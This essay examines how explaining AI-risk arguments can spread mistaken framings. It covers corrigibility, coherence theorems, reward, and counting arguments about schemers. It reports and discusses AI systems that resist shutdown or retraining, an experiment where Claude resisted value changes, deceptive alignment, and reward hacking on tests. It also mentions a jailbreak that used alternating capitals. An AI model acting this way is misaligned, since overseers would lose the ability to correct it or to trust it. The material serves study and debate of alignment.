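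MIRI's answer is that the AI can also refuse to shut down, learn everything it can about what people want, and then act on that. Suppose acting on a guess is worth 0.5 to the AI, letting people carry on without it is worth 0.7, and learning first and then acting is worth nearly 1. So an AI defers only while it has more to learn, and if it can foresee having nothing left to learn, it has a reason to protect itself now.

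This does no harm if the AI ends up with the right goal. Alexander gives the example of an AI with the wrong goal, which is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People argue that it should let them switch it off, because if it makes the paperclips now, it will never be sure it chose the right colour. It asks them for the colour, they say red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips. Soares and colleagues had made much the same point in 2015 with an AI that maximises people's inner satisfaction. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

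Alexander writes that he struggled with the argument for a very long time and felt silly once he understood it. His explanation took readers a few minutes to follow. It also let Russell object that an AI could be certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except paperclips in three colours. Yudkowsky answered that an AI doesn't have to be certain, because it stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering. He thought that any rule anyone could currently write down would leave the AI with a disastrous goal at that point.

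The two sides also read one of Alexander's phrases differently. He had written that the same problem arises if the AI's utility function is only 0.1% different from the human one. Russell took this to mean that people would get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which he said was probably far better than they would manage alone. But a utility function could also differ slightly by leaving out one thing that people need, and an AI that maximises it might sacrifice that thing entirely. It is unclear from Alexander's sentence which kind of difference he meant, so a learner who repeats it should expect to be asked which one they mean.

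Alexander printed both men's replies and said he didn't feel able to judge between two people who knew so much more than he did. He suggested that the disagreement depended on whether an AI could end up with a wrong picture of human wishes that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky's position makes sense if it could, and Russell's does if it couldn't. Of the abilities that make up understanding, Alexander had shown that he could rebuild the argument and find where it was open to dispute, but he did not judge it.

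Some of his readers doubted the whole discussion. One argued that an AI is either so far beyond us that no clever arrangement of goals will hold it, or weak enough that we can use an ordinary off button. Another replied that some intelligences fall in between, such as people, who can be turned off but may resist. That reply deals only with the off button. For an AI far beyond us, an explainer has to add that designers would choose its goals before it became so powerful, which is a different task from restraining it afterwards.

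### "Heads I win, tails you lose"

Alexander met a simpler objection after he wrote about an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, resisted attempts to change its values for the worse. Readers complained that alignment researchers would have raised the alarm whatever happened, warning that the model could fight people if it resisted, or that anyone could turn it evil if it gave in.

He first replied with a link to a 2015 encyclopedia entry, which showed that researchers had been worrying about AI that resists correction for almost ten years. In *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, he admits that this was more about winning the point than convincing anyone. The link wouldn't have helped a reader understand why such resistance mattered.

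His second attempt describes what training might produce. Developers train a model to predict text, answer questions and complete tasks, then reward it for being honest and ethical. The model will probably end up with a jumble of goals that are good in the situations its training covered and unreliable elsewhere. ChatGPT, for example, had learned to refuse a question about making methamphetamine, but for a while it would answer if the question was written in alternating capitals. Developers can keep finding such gaps and training them away. But a model that aims to keep its current goals will hide the gaps or pretend that the training has worked.

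This is a much better explanation, because Alexander gives the reader a mechanism and says which result would have been good news. He regards a model that doesn't resist retraining as the best case, so he was not going to raise the alarm whatever the result. He overstates the result when he calls the experiment proof that AIs fight changes to their goals, since one experiment can show that a model sometimes does this but not how common it is.

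He says little about the other half of the complaint. A model that accepts any correction will also accept correction from someone with bad intentions, and he doesn't explain what would prevent that. A newcomer who started by asking about an off switch could reasonably ask next who controls it. Someone who wants corrigible AI has to say who may correct it and what will stop them from abusing that power, perhaps the company's own rules, outside auditors or the law.

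## When a fluent explanation passes on a mistaken framing

Explaining an argument may show a learner that one step doesn't follow from the last, or that she has drifted from her source, but it won't show her whether the source is right. A tour guide who learned a town from a map that leaves out a bridge can describe the long way round without hesitating, and every turn will match the map. The visitors have never seen the town, so they won't ask about the bridge.

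Suppose, with invented numbers, that a source has a 70% chance of being right, and that people who have studied it explain it fluently 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong. After a fluent explanation, the chance that the source is right is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.9} = 0.7$$

which is what it was before. If errors in the source made people stumble, so that only 60% of them could explain a wrong source fluently, the chance would rise to 78%. A fluent explanation is therefore evidence for the source only if its errors are the kind that make people stumble. A contradiction often is. A missing alternative usually isn't, because an explainer can leave out an idea she has never met without disturbing anything else she says. A newcomer who knows only what she has told him can't supply it either.

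### Finding a rule and judging it

In *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, Brockbank and Walker (2022) tested separately whether explaining helps people think of a good hypothesis and whether it helps them judge one. In their first experiment, 86 students looked at eight pictures of fishing lures, each made of two coloured shapes, and learned which had caught a fish. Half explained each result in writing, and the other half described the lure. A lure worked if its bottom shape was pointy. Of the students who explained, 51.2% found this rule, compared with 18.6% of those who described.

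The explainers remembered the lures no better than the describers did, and they mentioned fewer features, about 1.1 per lure compared with 3.8. But they more often used general words, such as "pointy" where a describer would write "triangle", and they suggested reasons why a lure might work. Some of these reasons had little to do with the evidence. One student thought a lure in a picture might have a smell that fish like.

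In the second experiment, 164 other students explained or described the same lures. The researchers then asked them to rate how good each of eight possible rules was, from 1 to 100, with all the evidence still on the screen.

| Rule for which lures catch fish | Results it fits | Average rating by explainers | Average rating by describers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointy shape on the bottom | 8 of 8 | 81.1 | 84.9 |
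| Yellow shape, or a diamond on the bottom | 8 of 8 (7 on another reading) | 63.8 | 61.6 |
| Rounded top shaped like a fish | 6 of 8 | 44.5 | 39.4 |
| Bright top that shows up under water | 6 of 8 | 40.3 | 38.0 |

None of the differences between explainers and describers was statistically significant. In the first experiment, explainers rated the true rule slightly higher, but nearly everyone rated it close to the maximum, and the difference was not significant once the researchers allowed for variation between individuals.

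Judging was easy in this experiment, and Brockbank and Walker think explaining might matter more where judging is hard. They mention an earlier study with counterintuitive statistics problems, in which explaining helped even people who already had the correct procedure. But the researchers gave the students in the second experiment the alternatives, an advantage most explainers lack. Someone who explains mesa-optimization to a friend has only one account to offer, and the friend has no other account to compare it with.

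The lure experiments also favoured explainers because the true rule was broad and had an obvious reason behind it (hooks are pointy), and explaining tends to lead people towards rules like that. In 2013 Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder found that when a broad pattern had exceptions, people who explained as they learned did worse than people who didn't, because they kept looking for a pattern that covered every case. This is a worry for alignment, where a single memorable principle ("any capable agent will seek power") is easier to explain than a list of conditions under which it holds.

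### Coming to believe one's own explanation

Explaining a claim can also make a person more confident in it. In 1980 Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people two case histories of firefighters. For some participants the cases suggested that risk-takers make better firefighters, and for others that they make worse ones. Some participants wrote an explanation of the link. The researchers then admitted that they had made the cases up. Many participants still believed in the link, and explaining it seemed to be part of the reason. Either link is easy to explain, since a risk-taker might go into a burning house that others avoid or might get his whole crew killed.

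Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this sort in 1991 and concluded that people become more confident in a hypothesis whenever a task requires them to treat it as true for a while. Anyone who explains an argument to a newcomer has to treat the argument as true in this way.

The audience can also influence an explanation. In a 1978 experiment, Tory Higgins and William Rholes asked people to describe a man to a listener who supposedly liked or disliked him. Participants slanted their descriptions to suit the listener, and their own memories and impressions of the man were later slanted the same way.

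The evidence for these effects varies. The finding that explainers were better at discovering the lure rule agrees with earlier experiments on learning categories, while the finding about judging rests mostly on the second lure experiment. Anderson found the firefighter effect again in later work. Other psychologists have repeated Higgins and Rholes's result, but in 2005 Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and Stephan Groll found that people's memories shifted only when they had addressed someone from their own group, not an outsider.

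If that limit holds for arguments as well as for descriptions of people, a learner who explains the argument for corrigibility to her AI safety reading group may be more likely to convince herself of it than one who explains it to her dentist. None of these experiments used arguments about AI, and a few minutes in a laboratory are very different from years in a field. The three disputes below are therefore useful cases, because in each, many capable people had explained the standard account before someone objected to it.

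### Which theorem?

One common argument for expecting dangerous AI starts with an agent making trades. Suppose the agent prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice, and juice to coffee, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. It starts with coffee, pays for juice, then tea, then coffee, and ends up with the coffee it started with and three pennies fewer. A capable agent would stop wasting money like this. According to the usual explanation, "coherence theorems" show that the only way to avoid every such loss is to maximise expected utility, so capable AI systems will do that.

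Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains that if coherence arguments work, advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, meaning that it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Rohin Shah had argued that this conclusion doesn't follow, and Grace set out the standard reasoning to defend a version of it.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks an earlier step, the claim that certain theorems show an agent will be liable to choose dominated strategies (ones that are worse than some other available strategy) unless it behaves as an expected utility maximiser. He observes that people in AI safety often cite such theorems but tend to be vague about which ones they mean. He says this is because no such theorems exist, and that anyone who had tried to be precise would have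 discovered this.

The best-known candidate is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, then there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent prefers gamble $A$ to gamble $B$ exactly when

$$E[u(A)] > E[u(B)]$$

The theorem implies nothing about an agent that breaks one of its conditions. To show that such an agent will lose something, an explainer needs a separate argument for each condition. The juice story is an argument for one of them, transitivity, which forbids circular preferences.

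Completeness, another of the conditions, is harder to defend. It requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose someone can't choose between a job in Paris and a job in Rome. If she were exactly indifferent, cutting the Paris salary by £100 would make her prefer Rome. But after the cut she still can't choose, even though she prefers the original Paris job to the lower-paid one. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to give Rome the same value as both Paris jobs while giving the two Paris jobs different values.

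She seems open to exploitation. She might trade the Paris job for the one in Rome, then trade Rome for the Paris job at a lower salary, and lose £100. But she can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. This rules out the second trade and leaves her preferences as incomplete as before. A defender of the argument could answer that once she refuses the second trade, she is behaving like someone who prefers Rome. Whether that counts as having a preference is one of the central questions in the dispute.

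Several readers rejected Thornley's claim. One, commenting on *There are no coherence theorems*, thought it seemed wrong, and that a critic had to argue harder against completeness and rule out other ways of showing that incoherent agents can be exploited. Another complained that the title depended on a narrow definition. Under a looser definition that Yudkowsky had used, a coherence theorem is any result showing that an agent that avoids a certain kind of self-defeating behaviour is also consistent in a certain way, and many such results exist. Wentworth later published *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), which assumes that every action has one certain result and that the agent cares only about the final state. The theorem is useful for clearing up confusions, but a setting without chance is a poor test of a claim about *expected* utility.

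Thornley exposed the issue by asking explainers to name the theorem and state its full conclusion. A lay newcomer is unlikely to ask for this. He can follow the juice story, which is correct for the case it describes, and "mathematicians have proved the general case" sounds like a reason not to ask further. A decision theorist would probably have asked within minutes, because incomplete preferences are a standard topic in that field.

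Even so, an expert can answer the wrong argument. One defender of coherence arguments said that technically educated critics most often go wrong because they have heard only of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and assume the debate is about that. Other results, such as Leonard Savage's theorem and the complete class theorem, start from different assumptions. If the explainer can't say which result she is relying on, she can't tell whether the decision theorist's objection applies.

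Authority had also played a part. One reader of Thornley's post was struck that, "if this post is right", Yudkowsky could be wrong despite writing with such confidence and such disdain for people who disagreed. Learners who accepted the theorems because they trusted Yudkowsky could easily have accepted Thornley's refutation in the same way.

### What reward does to a network

In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's behaviour and adjust the system so that behaviour with a high score, or reward, becomes more likely. People explaining this often say that the system learns to want reward, much as a dog wants biscuits, and that a clever enough system will therefore seize control of whatever produces the reward.

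Alex Turner criticised this account in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza is a reward optimizer if it would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner argued that training doesn't generally produce agents like this.

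His reason is clearest from the rule that one simple training method, REINFORCE, uses to adjust the network's numbers, $\theta$, after the agent takes an action $a$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\alpha$ sets the size of each adjustment, and $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$. For example, an agent might have a single number, $\theta$, and go for pizza with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. $\theta$ starts at 0, so the probability is 50%. The agent goes for the pizza, and the developers' program gives it a reward of 1. With $\alpha$ set to 1, the rule moves $\theta$ to 0.5, and the agent will now go for pizza 62% of the time. A reward of 0 would have left $\theta$ unchanged.

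The reward determined how far the number moved. The agent never received it the way a dog gets a biscuit, and the agent needn't represent reward at all. Turner describes reward as chiseling thinking into a network. The finished network may pursue reward, or it may pursue something else.

Some researchers replied that few people had made the mistake, and that specialists mostly use "the agent maximises reward" as shorthand. Others gave cases where the phrase is literally true, such as a program that plans by predicting the reward of each possible action. In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" policy gradient methods like REINFORCE, in which the agent isn't built to predict the consequences of its actions.

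*When is reward ever the optimization target* contains a counterexample that falls within those limits. It concerns an agent trained by REINFORCE to choose between options when the better one occasionally changes. With invented numbers, suppose that one lever pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have just swapped. Each failure of the usual lever is four times as likely if they have. After five failures in a row, the odds that they have swapped are

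$$\frac{1}{999} \times 4^5 = \frac{1024}{999}$$

or slightly better than even. After four, they are only about one to four. An agent that wants as much reward as possible should therefore change levers after the fifth failure. Training will favour a network that does so, and such a network behaves as if it were keeping track of the odds and maximising reward. The training rule contains no plan to get reward, but it can produce a network that has one.

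The example is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the update rule that networks *can't* pursue reward. It is a weaker reply to Turner's definition because pulling the right lever and getting reward are the same thing here, so nobody can see which the agent would choose if the two differed.

The dispute has since moved to language models, which sometimes cheat on tasks, for instance by making a faulty program pass its tests. One critic takes this as proof that the models pursue reward. Turner nearly conceded that some of the essay's predictions had failed, but then decided that the usual name for such cheating, "reward hacking", had misled him. A model that cheats this way may be trying to pass the tests, or may have learned a habit of taking shortcuts, and neither is the same as pursuing reward. A reader who agrees with Turner cites the experiment in which Claude resisted changes to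 its values and deliberately chose some outputs that would not earn the most reward.

A learner could have noticed the problem by replacing the word, as McDermott advised. "The system wants the number that scales its adjustments" is a surprising claim, and she would at least want to know how the system found out about the number. A lay listener might ask the same thing ("Does it know it's being scored?") if the comparison to a dog and its biscuits hadn't already suggested an answer.

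A machine-learning researcher knows the update rule, so she is better placed to object. But she might not, because textbooks in her field routinely describe agents as maximising reward, and the explainer's sentence would sound familiar. Turner credits many conversations with Quintin Pope, another researcher, who kept challenging his implicit assumptions. Pope knew the subject and was willing to question how people in it talked, and an explainer can't count on finding both in one listener.

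### More ways to go wrong than right

People who discuss AI risk often call a deceptively aligned system a schemer. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on schemers, gives an argument for expecting them, which many people have found persuasive. A system with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to behave well in training, while a system that behaves well without scheming needs one of a few specific goals. Since there are more ways to be a schemer, training will probably produce one, other things being equal.

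Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, tested the counting argument on a question with a known answer. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. There are far more ways to do badly on new examples than to do well, so by the same reasoning nearly every network should overfit.

One example is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has about 430 million digits. The network trained on only 992 problems. Almost all the assignments that get those 992 right get nearly everything else wrong, yet the trained network did well on problems outside its training set.

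Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained bad networks that got nearly all their training examples right but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. The internal numbers of these networks were often close to those of the good networks. Ordinary training still found a network that scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability if nobody has a reason to favour any of them. The results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If the only two are that an event happens or that it doesn't, any event has a 50% chance. Without the rule, they argue, there is little reason to expect schemers, and they put the chance that scheming emerges on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less.

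Carlsmith replied with the example of Bob, who ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all we know, we should think he quite likely ate Chinese food. Then we learn that the city also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and that Bob went golfing last week. Counting would have led us to expect the cinema, but that mistake gives us very little reason to change our guess about dinner. Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also discourages schemers. Carlsmith wasn't sure that it does, since a schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards.

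Evan Hubinger objected that the parody counts the wrong things. Many settings of a network's parameters produce the same behaviour, and simpler behaviours have more such settings. Suppose, as a toy version, that a program is a string of 40 bits. A simple rule that uses 10 bits leaves 30 free, so about a billion strings implement it, while a complicated rule that uses 30 bits leaves 10 free, so only 1,024 strings do. Even if a thousand complicated rules fit the training data, the simple rule has about a thousand times as many strings as all of them combined. Anyone who counts strings will therefore expect a network to learn the simple rule and do well on new examples.

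The toy version partly matches what researchers find in practice. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that common network designs tend to fit data with relatively simple functions, and that many researchers regard this tendency as a key to the networks' success. They also found tasks where it hurts performance.

### Teal lines and black shapes

The argument came up again in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom and criticise it for offering metaphors where they expected evidence. The book's online material addresses why an AI would aim at anything except what its developers trained it to aim at. Its short answer is "Because there are many ways to perform well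 in training."

One reader asked why the book hadn't dealt with an objection from Paul Christiano. Christiano thinks natural selection is a weak analogy for training and animal breeding is a better one, because developers can shape a model deliberately. He expects that if careful breeders had selected people for friendliness, the resulting people would be friendly, at least within the range of abilities people have now.

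A member of MIRI's staff answered with an analogy from an essay written for a general audience. Teal lines represent the tests developers use, and a plain black shape that fits the lines represents the AI they want. Very different black shapes fit the same lines just as well. By analogy, an AI that passes every test could still be almost anything. The staff member added that a tiger is bright orange because its prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection on one feature had produced a surprising result in another, which the prey couldn't monitor.

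The critic, who agreed that superintelligent AI is terrifying, thought the shapes explained the danger badly. Networks favour simple functions, so training doesn't pick at random among the shapes that fit. An explainer therefore has to say why the simplest shape would be bad. If the real difficulty is that nobody knows which training data would lead to the behaviour people want, the explainer should say that nobody knows which teal lines to draw. The critic also asked how companies could train useful assistants if fitting the lines left the shape undetermined.

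The staff member had already thought of the point about simplicity but left it out of the essay for lack of time. The answer was that a shape can look plain on the page and still be strange in a third dimension that the lines don't extend into. On this view, a tendency towards simplicity is a reason for slightly more hope but doesn't remove the problem.

A second staff member then tried several times to restate the critic's objection and asked for corrections. The two found they agreed that developers don't yet know how to choose data that would make a superintelligent AI safe, so the disagreement about the shapes seemed like a quibble to the staff member. The critic replied with a comparison: "All squares are quadrilaterals; all rectangles are quadrilaterals; therefore, all squares are rectangles." The premises and conclusion are true, but the argument is invalid, and someone who learns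 it has learned to reason badly about shapes.

The restatements also turned up a wrong word that a general reader would never have noticed. The essay said that many different complex "architectures" would pass the tests. To people who build networks, the architecture is the part engineers design, such as the number of layers, and training doesn't change it. The numbers inside the network vary instead, and many different sets of them can compute nearly the same function.

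The second staff member had helped teach courses on alignment and AI governance and had gone through the reading several times, but was still unsure how the tendency towards simple functions affected the analogy. The critic suggested reading a standard textbook on deep learning. The staff member preferred to spend the time persuading policymakers, which is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to stop the AI race. But policymakers are unlikely to ask how training selects among functions that fit the data, so an explainer who talks mainly to them could repeat the analogy for years without hearing the objection.

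The critic also had to revise a review of Belrose and Pope's essay. The critic had first given the essay a very grudging +9 for its central point about overfitting, but cut the rating to +1 after the researcher Steven Byrnes responded with a version of the counting argument that avoids the parody.

Byrnes compares two specifications. One consists of "the goal is" followed by arbitrary bits, and the other must set those bits to mean helpfulness. If 20 bits specify the goal, only about one setting in a million is the helpful one. Training doesn't remove the others if the system is capable enough to see that giving the right answers serves whatever goal it has. So one can expect networks to do well on new examples and still expect a very capable one to have the wrong goal. Byrnes grants that deception takes extra computation, which makes it somewhat less likely. He also agrees that the argument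 is worth almost nothing if such deception is unlikely for other reasons.

The calculation assumes that a mind has a slot that any goal can fit into. Belrose and Pope criticized this assumption in 2024. They consider such a slot inefficient, because a system that could serve any goal has to keep abilities it doesn't need for its current one. They regard an AI's goals as a convenient summary of its behavior, with no separate component behind them. If they are right, there is no list of goals for training to select from. People explaining either side usually leave out the slot assumption, although much of the disagreement depends on it.

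*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle from geometry. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats different things as equally likely, and nobody can say which is correct without knowing how the chord was chosen.

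A commenter objected that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any reasonable way of counting them. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and compared it to one about DNA. Hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce an animal with legs, yet evolution has produced legs on many intelligent animals because legs are useful. The author still allowed that counting gives some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how developers train AI systems.

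A machine-learning researcher would very likely have caught the mistake in the simplest version of the argument, since overfitting is among the first things she learned about. She would ask why the same reasoning doesn't apply to the networks she trains every day, and an explainer who knew only the shapes couldn't answer. But the researcher might then dismiss the conclusion along with the argument. To prevent that, the explainer would need to know Byrnes's version and say that it assumes a system capable enough to pretend to comply during training, with a goal that can vary independently of everything else the system has learned.

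## Stricter versions of the exercise

An explainer can't always find a machine-learning researcher to question her, but she can change the exercise so that reciting a familiar explanation is no longer enough. Each of the six changes below exposes only some failures.

### Closing the source and waiting

The simplest change is to wait before writing the explanation. A learner reads an account of mesa-optimization, puts it away, and writes her explanation from memory the next day. Then she opens the source and marks every step she left out, altered or added. She also underlines any phrase that matches the source word for word, because she could have written it without thinking.

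This version has the best experimental support, from the studies of delayed summaries and of teaching without notes. But the delays before summarising were typically minutes, so waiting until the next day is a guess, and waiting helps less with an argument she knows by heart. It also can't expose a mistake in the source, because she may remember the mistake as well as the rest.

### Banning the key words

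In the party game Taboo, a player has to get a partner to say a word such as "baseball" without using that word or five related ones. In *Taboo Your Words*, Yudkowsky (2008) recommends a similar rule for arguments. The speaker gives up the troublesome word and its short synonyms, and instead describes what she expects to observe and what mechanism would produce it.

In Yudkowsky's example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. If they can't use the word "sound", Albert has to say that the tree causes vibrations in the air, and Barry has to say that nobody hears it, and they agree on both claims. Banning a word can also uncover a hidden disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would expect artificial intelligence within thirty years, but that they might be expecting very different things if they had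 to describe it without that term.

McDermott's trick of replacing a word with a meaningless label shows how much an explanation depended on the word. Banning the word goes further, because the speaker has to say what it stood for. *Taboo Your Words* warns against inventing a new word as a substitute. LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo* compares the method to "unpacking" in philosophy, which also requires more than a synonym.

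Suppose a learner writes this about mesa-optimization:

> Training can produce a mesa-optimizer whose goal differs from the base objective. It will act aligned until deployment and then pursue its real goal.

Her mentor bans "mesa-optimizer", "goal", "objective", "aligned" and "pursue", along with close relatives such as "want" and "try". She might rewrite the passage like this:

> Developers adjust the numbers in a network until its outputs score well on a measure they wrote. The finished network may work by predicting the result of each of several possible outputs, ranking those results, and giving the output whose result ranks highest. Its ranking and the developers' measure can favour the same output in every training case but different outputs elsewhere. Suppose the network also predicts that developers will change its numbers if it gives a low-scoring output, and that the changed network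 would give outputs whose results rank lower by its present ranking. Then it may give the high-scoring output for now, and a different one once it predicts no more changes.

The new version is about five times as long, mostly because she had to make decisions that the old one avoided:

- "Mesa-optimizer" left open whether the network compares predicted results or just reacts to what is in front of it. She has chosen the comparison, so her passage no longer covers a network that does the wrong thing out of habit.
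- "Goal" could have meant a ranking inside the network or a pattern that an observer sees in its behaviour. She has committed herself to a ranking inside the network, and researchers disagree about whether networks contain anything like that.
- "Differs" didn't specify where. The ranking and the measure have to favour the same outputs in training, or the developers' adjustments would have changed the network.
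- "Until deployment" has gone. The network's behaviour now depends on when it expects the changes to stop, which could be before deployment or long after it. "Will" has also become "may", because she needed two extra assumptions to explain why the network would wait.

She may now be relying on the word "ranking" instead. If the mentor bans that too, she has to say what the network computes and where in the network it does so, which nobody knows for most networks.

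One critic of the method worries that people use it to throw away good concepts. For example, someone might define "surprise" as observing an improbable event, then notice that any particular number plate is improbable, yet hardly anyone is surprised to see a car with the number 8713. They might decide that "surprise" is a confused word and stop using it instead of continuing to look for what it meant. A reader replied that the description had failed and the speaker should try another, and that it is easier to replace a word in one sentence than to capture its whole meaning. So a learner who can't replace "corrigible" has found something to work on, but she hasn't shown that the word is empty.

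Following the ban also doesn't show whether a clear description is true. Yudkowsky thinks the method works much better than defining one's terms, and *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*, a later set of guidelines, recommends practising it. Neither source includes a test of whether people who use the method understand more.

### Inventing an example and removing a premise

In *Call For Distillers*, Wentworth expects the ability to invent new examples to be one of the main limits on how well people distil research. The experiment on potemkin understanding suggests that examples are a harder test than definitions, at least for language models.

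In a stricter version, the explainer must find an example in a field her source never mentions, along with a similar case that doesn't quite fit. For mesa-optimization, she might use a library that promotes whichever assistants empty their trolleys of returned books fastest. One assistant cares whether readers can find the books, and another cares only about emptying the trolley. They behave the same while there is space on the shelves. When the shelves fill up, the first asks for more shelves and the second hides the remaining books in a cupboard.

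The near miss is a library assistant who shelves books out of habit and stands helplessly when the shelves are full. He has also stopped doing what the library needs, but he isn't competently pursuing something else. If the explainer can't say why this case doesn't fit the argument, she has probably understood the argument as "things go wrong after training".

A good example doesn't show that an argument is sound. People in the firefighter experiment easily explained a link that the researchers had made up.

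She can find out which premises the argument needs by numbering them and crossing them out one at a time. If the conclusion still follows without a premise, the argument doesn't need it. This would have shown the forum writer who compared people's future with that of dogs and chimpanzees that the AI didn't have to be smarter than any human. Unnecessary premises make an argument look weaker than it is. If four independent premises each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$. With three, it is 51%.

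The explainer should also cross out premises in pairs. For example, a system might resist shutdown by disabling the button or by talking the programmers out of pressing it. The argument still holds if the system lacks one of these abilities, but fails if it lacks both, so someone who removes only one premise at a time may conclude that neither matters.

The explainer can only cross out premises she has written down, so she will miss any she hasn't noticed, such as the assumption that a mind has a part that can hold any goal. The support for this version comes from disputes, such as Thornley's over completeness, in which a critic examined one condition by itself and asked what would happen without it.

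### Predicting an author and speaking for a rival

The explainer can also choose a question that an author has answered in a text she hasn't read, write down the answer she expects and her reasons, and then look up the author's answer.

In an online discussion, a critic of MIRI's views tried to predict how a defender of those views would answer an objection. The defender had argued that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about economics will probably reason badly about other things too, while one that cares less about people may predict everything just as well. The critic objected that developers can penalise wrong preferences in training as easily as false beliefs, and guessed at two replies. The first was that such penalties would work for simple AIs, but people would lose the ability to give feedback to more capable ones "because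 (????)". The second was that capable AIs would end up in situations far from anything in their training.

The question marks showed exactly what the critic did not understand. The defender's reply mostly gave different reasons from the ones the critic had guessed. An AI with an unrelated goal might come to believe that doing what its programmers want would serve that goal, and training would then have nothing to penalise. Skills tend to support one another, but an AI that has learned half of human values is under no pressure to learn the rest. The critic still disagreed, but was now answering the defender's reasons instead of guesses about them. The critic replied that feedback becomes more detailed as mistakes become smaller, so a model that had learned never to lie, for instance, would be penalised for refusing to lie to Nazis.

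It is easy to score predictions of an author's answers too generously. If the author answers "that won't work" to eight questions out of ten, someone who always predicts this will be right 80% of the time without understanding anything. The explainer should therefore score her reasons and choose questions on which the author's answers might surprise people. Even a perfect score would show only that she can think like the author.

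She can get outside the author's framing by writing the best case for a rival account and asking people who hold that account whether they would accept her version as their own. This is often called an ideological Turing test, and the critic doubted that the two guesses would pass one. To prepare for it, she has to learn an alternative, which an ordinary explanation doesn't require. Someone who explains deceptive alignment by counting possible goals would have to explain why Belrose and Pope think there is no list of goals to count. The test won't expose an assumption that both sides share or show which side is right.

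| Change | What the explainer does | Failure it can expose | Failure it can miss | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book after a delay | Writes from memory, then compares with the source | Relying on fresh wording | A long-rehearsed argument; errors in the source | Experiments, mostly on short science texts |
| Word ban | Describes observations and mechanisms without the key terms | A word with two meanings, or none | A clear but false description | Worked examples and users' recommendations |
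| New example | Invents a case and a near miss | Knowing the definition but not how to use it | A good example of a bad argument | An experiment on language models; experience of distillers |
| Premise removal | Crosses out premises singly and in pairs | Not knowing what the conclusion depends on | Premises nobody has stated | Published disputes |
| Prediction | Writes the author's answer and reasons before reading them | Knowing the conclusions but not the reasons | A mistaken framing, faithfully learned | Individual cases |
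| Rival framing | States an opposing view and asks its holders to correct it | Knowing only one account | Assumptions that both sides share | Individual cases |

### Asking the author

An explainer can ask the person who made the argument to check her version. The writer who expanded Kulveit's list of corrigibility safeguards showed him a draft. The writer had sorted the safeguards into five groups and added some remarks, including that they knew of no experiments demonstrating an AI that was uncertain about its goals. Kulveit could say whether the groups and explanations matched what he had meant. Even so, the writer warned that the post might not represent Kulveit's thoughts accurately, and the published version still contained the slip from paperclips to stamps.

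His comments also couldn't show that the safeguards would work. Because he had written the list in Yudkowsky's frame, even a faithful account of it would have passed on a framing he hadn't chosen.

Checking an explanation is harder when the argument is old and people disagree about what it was. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) restates what MIRI's researchers had argued years earlier. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a person wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron.

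Barnett thought these stories were about the difficulty of specifying a function that scores outcomes roughly as people would, and the difficulty of getting an AI to care about that function. By 2023, people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. Barnett concluded that specifying the function had turned out to be easier than MIRI expected, and that MIRI's researchers should be somewhat more hopeful. He supported his reading with quotations, such as Soares's remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

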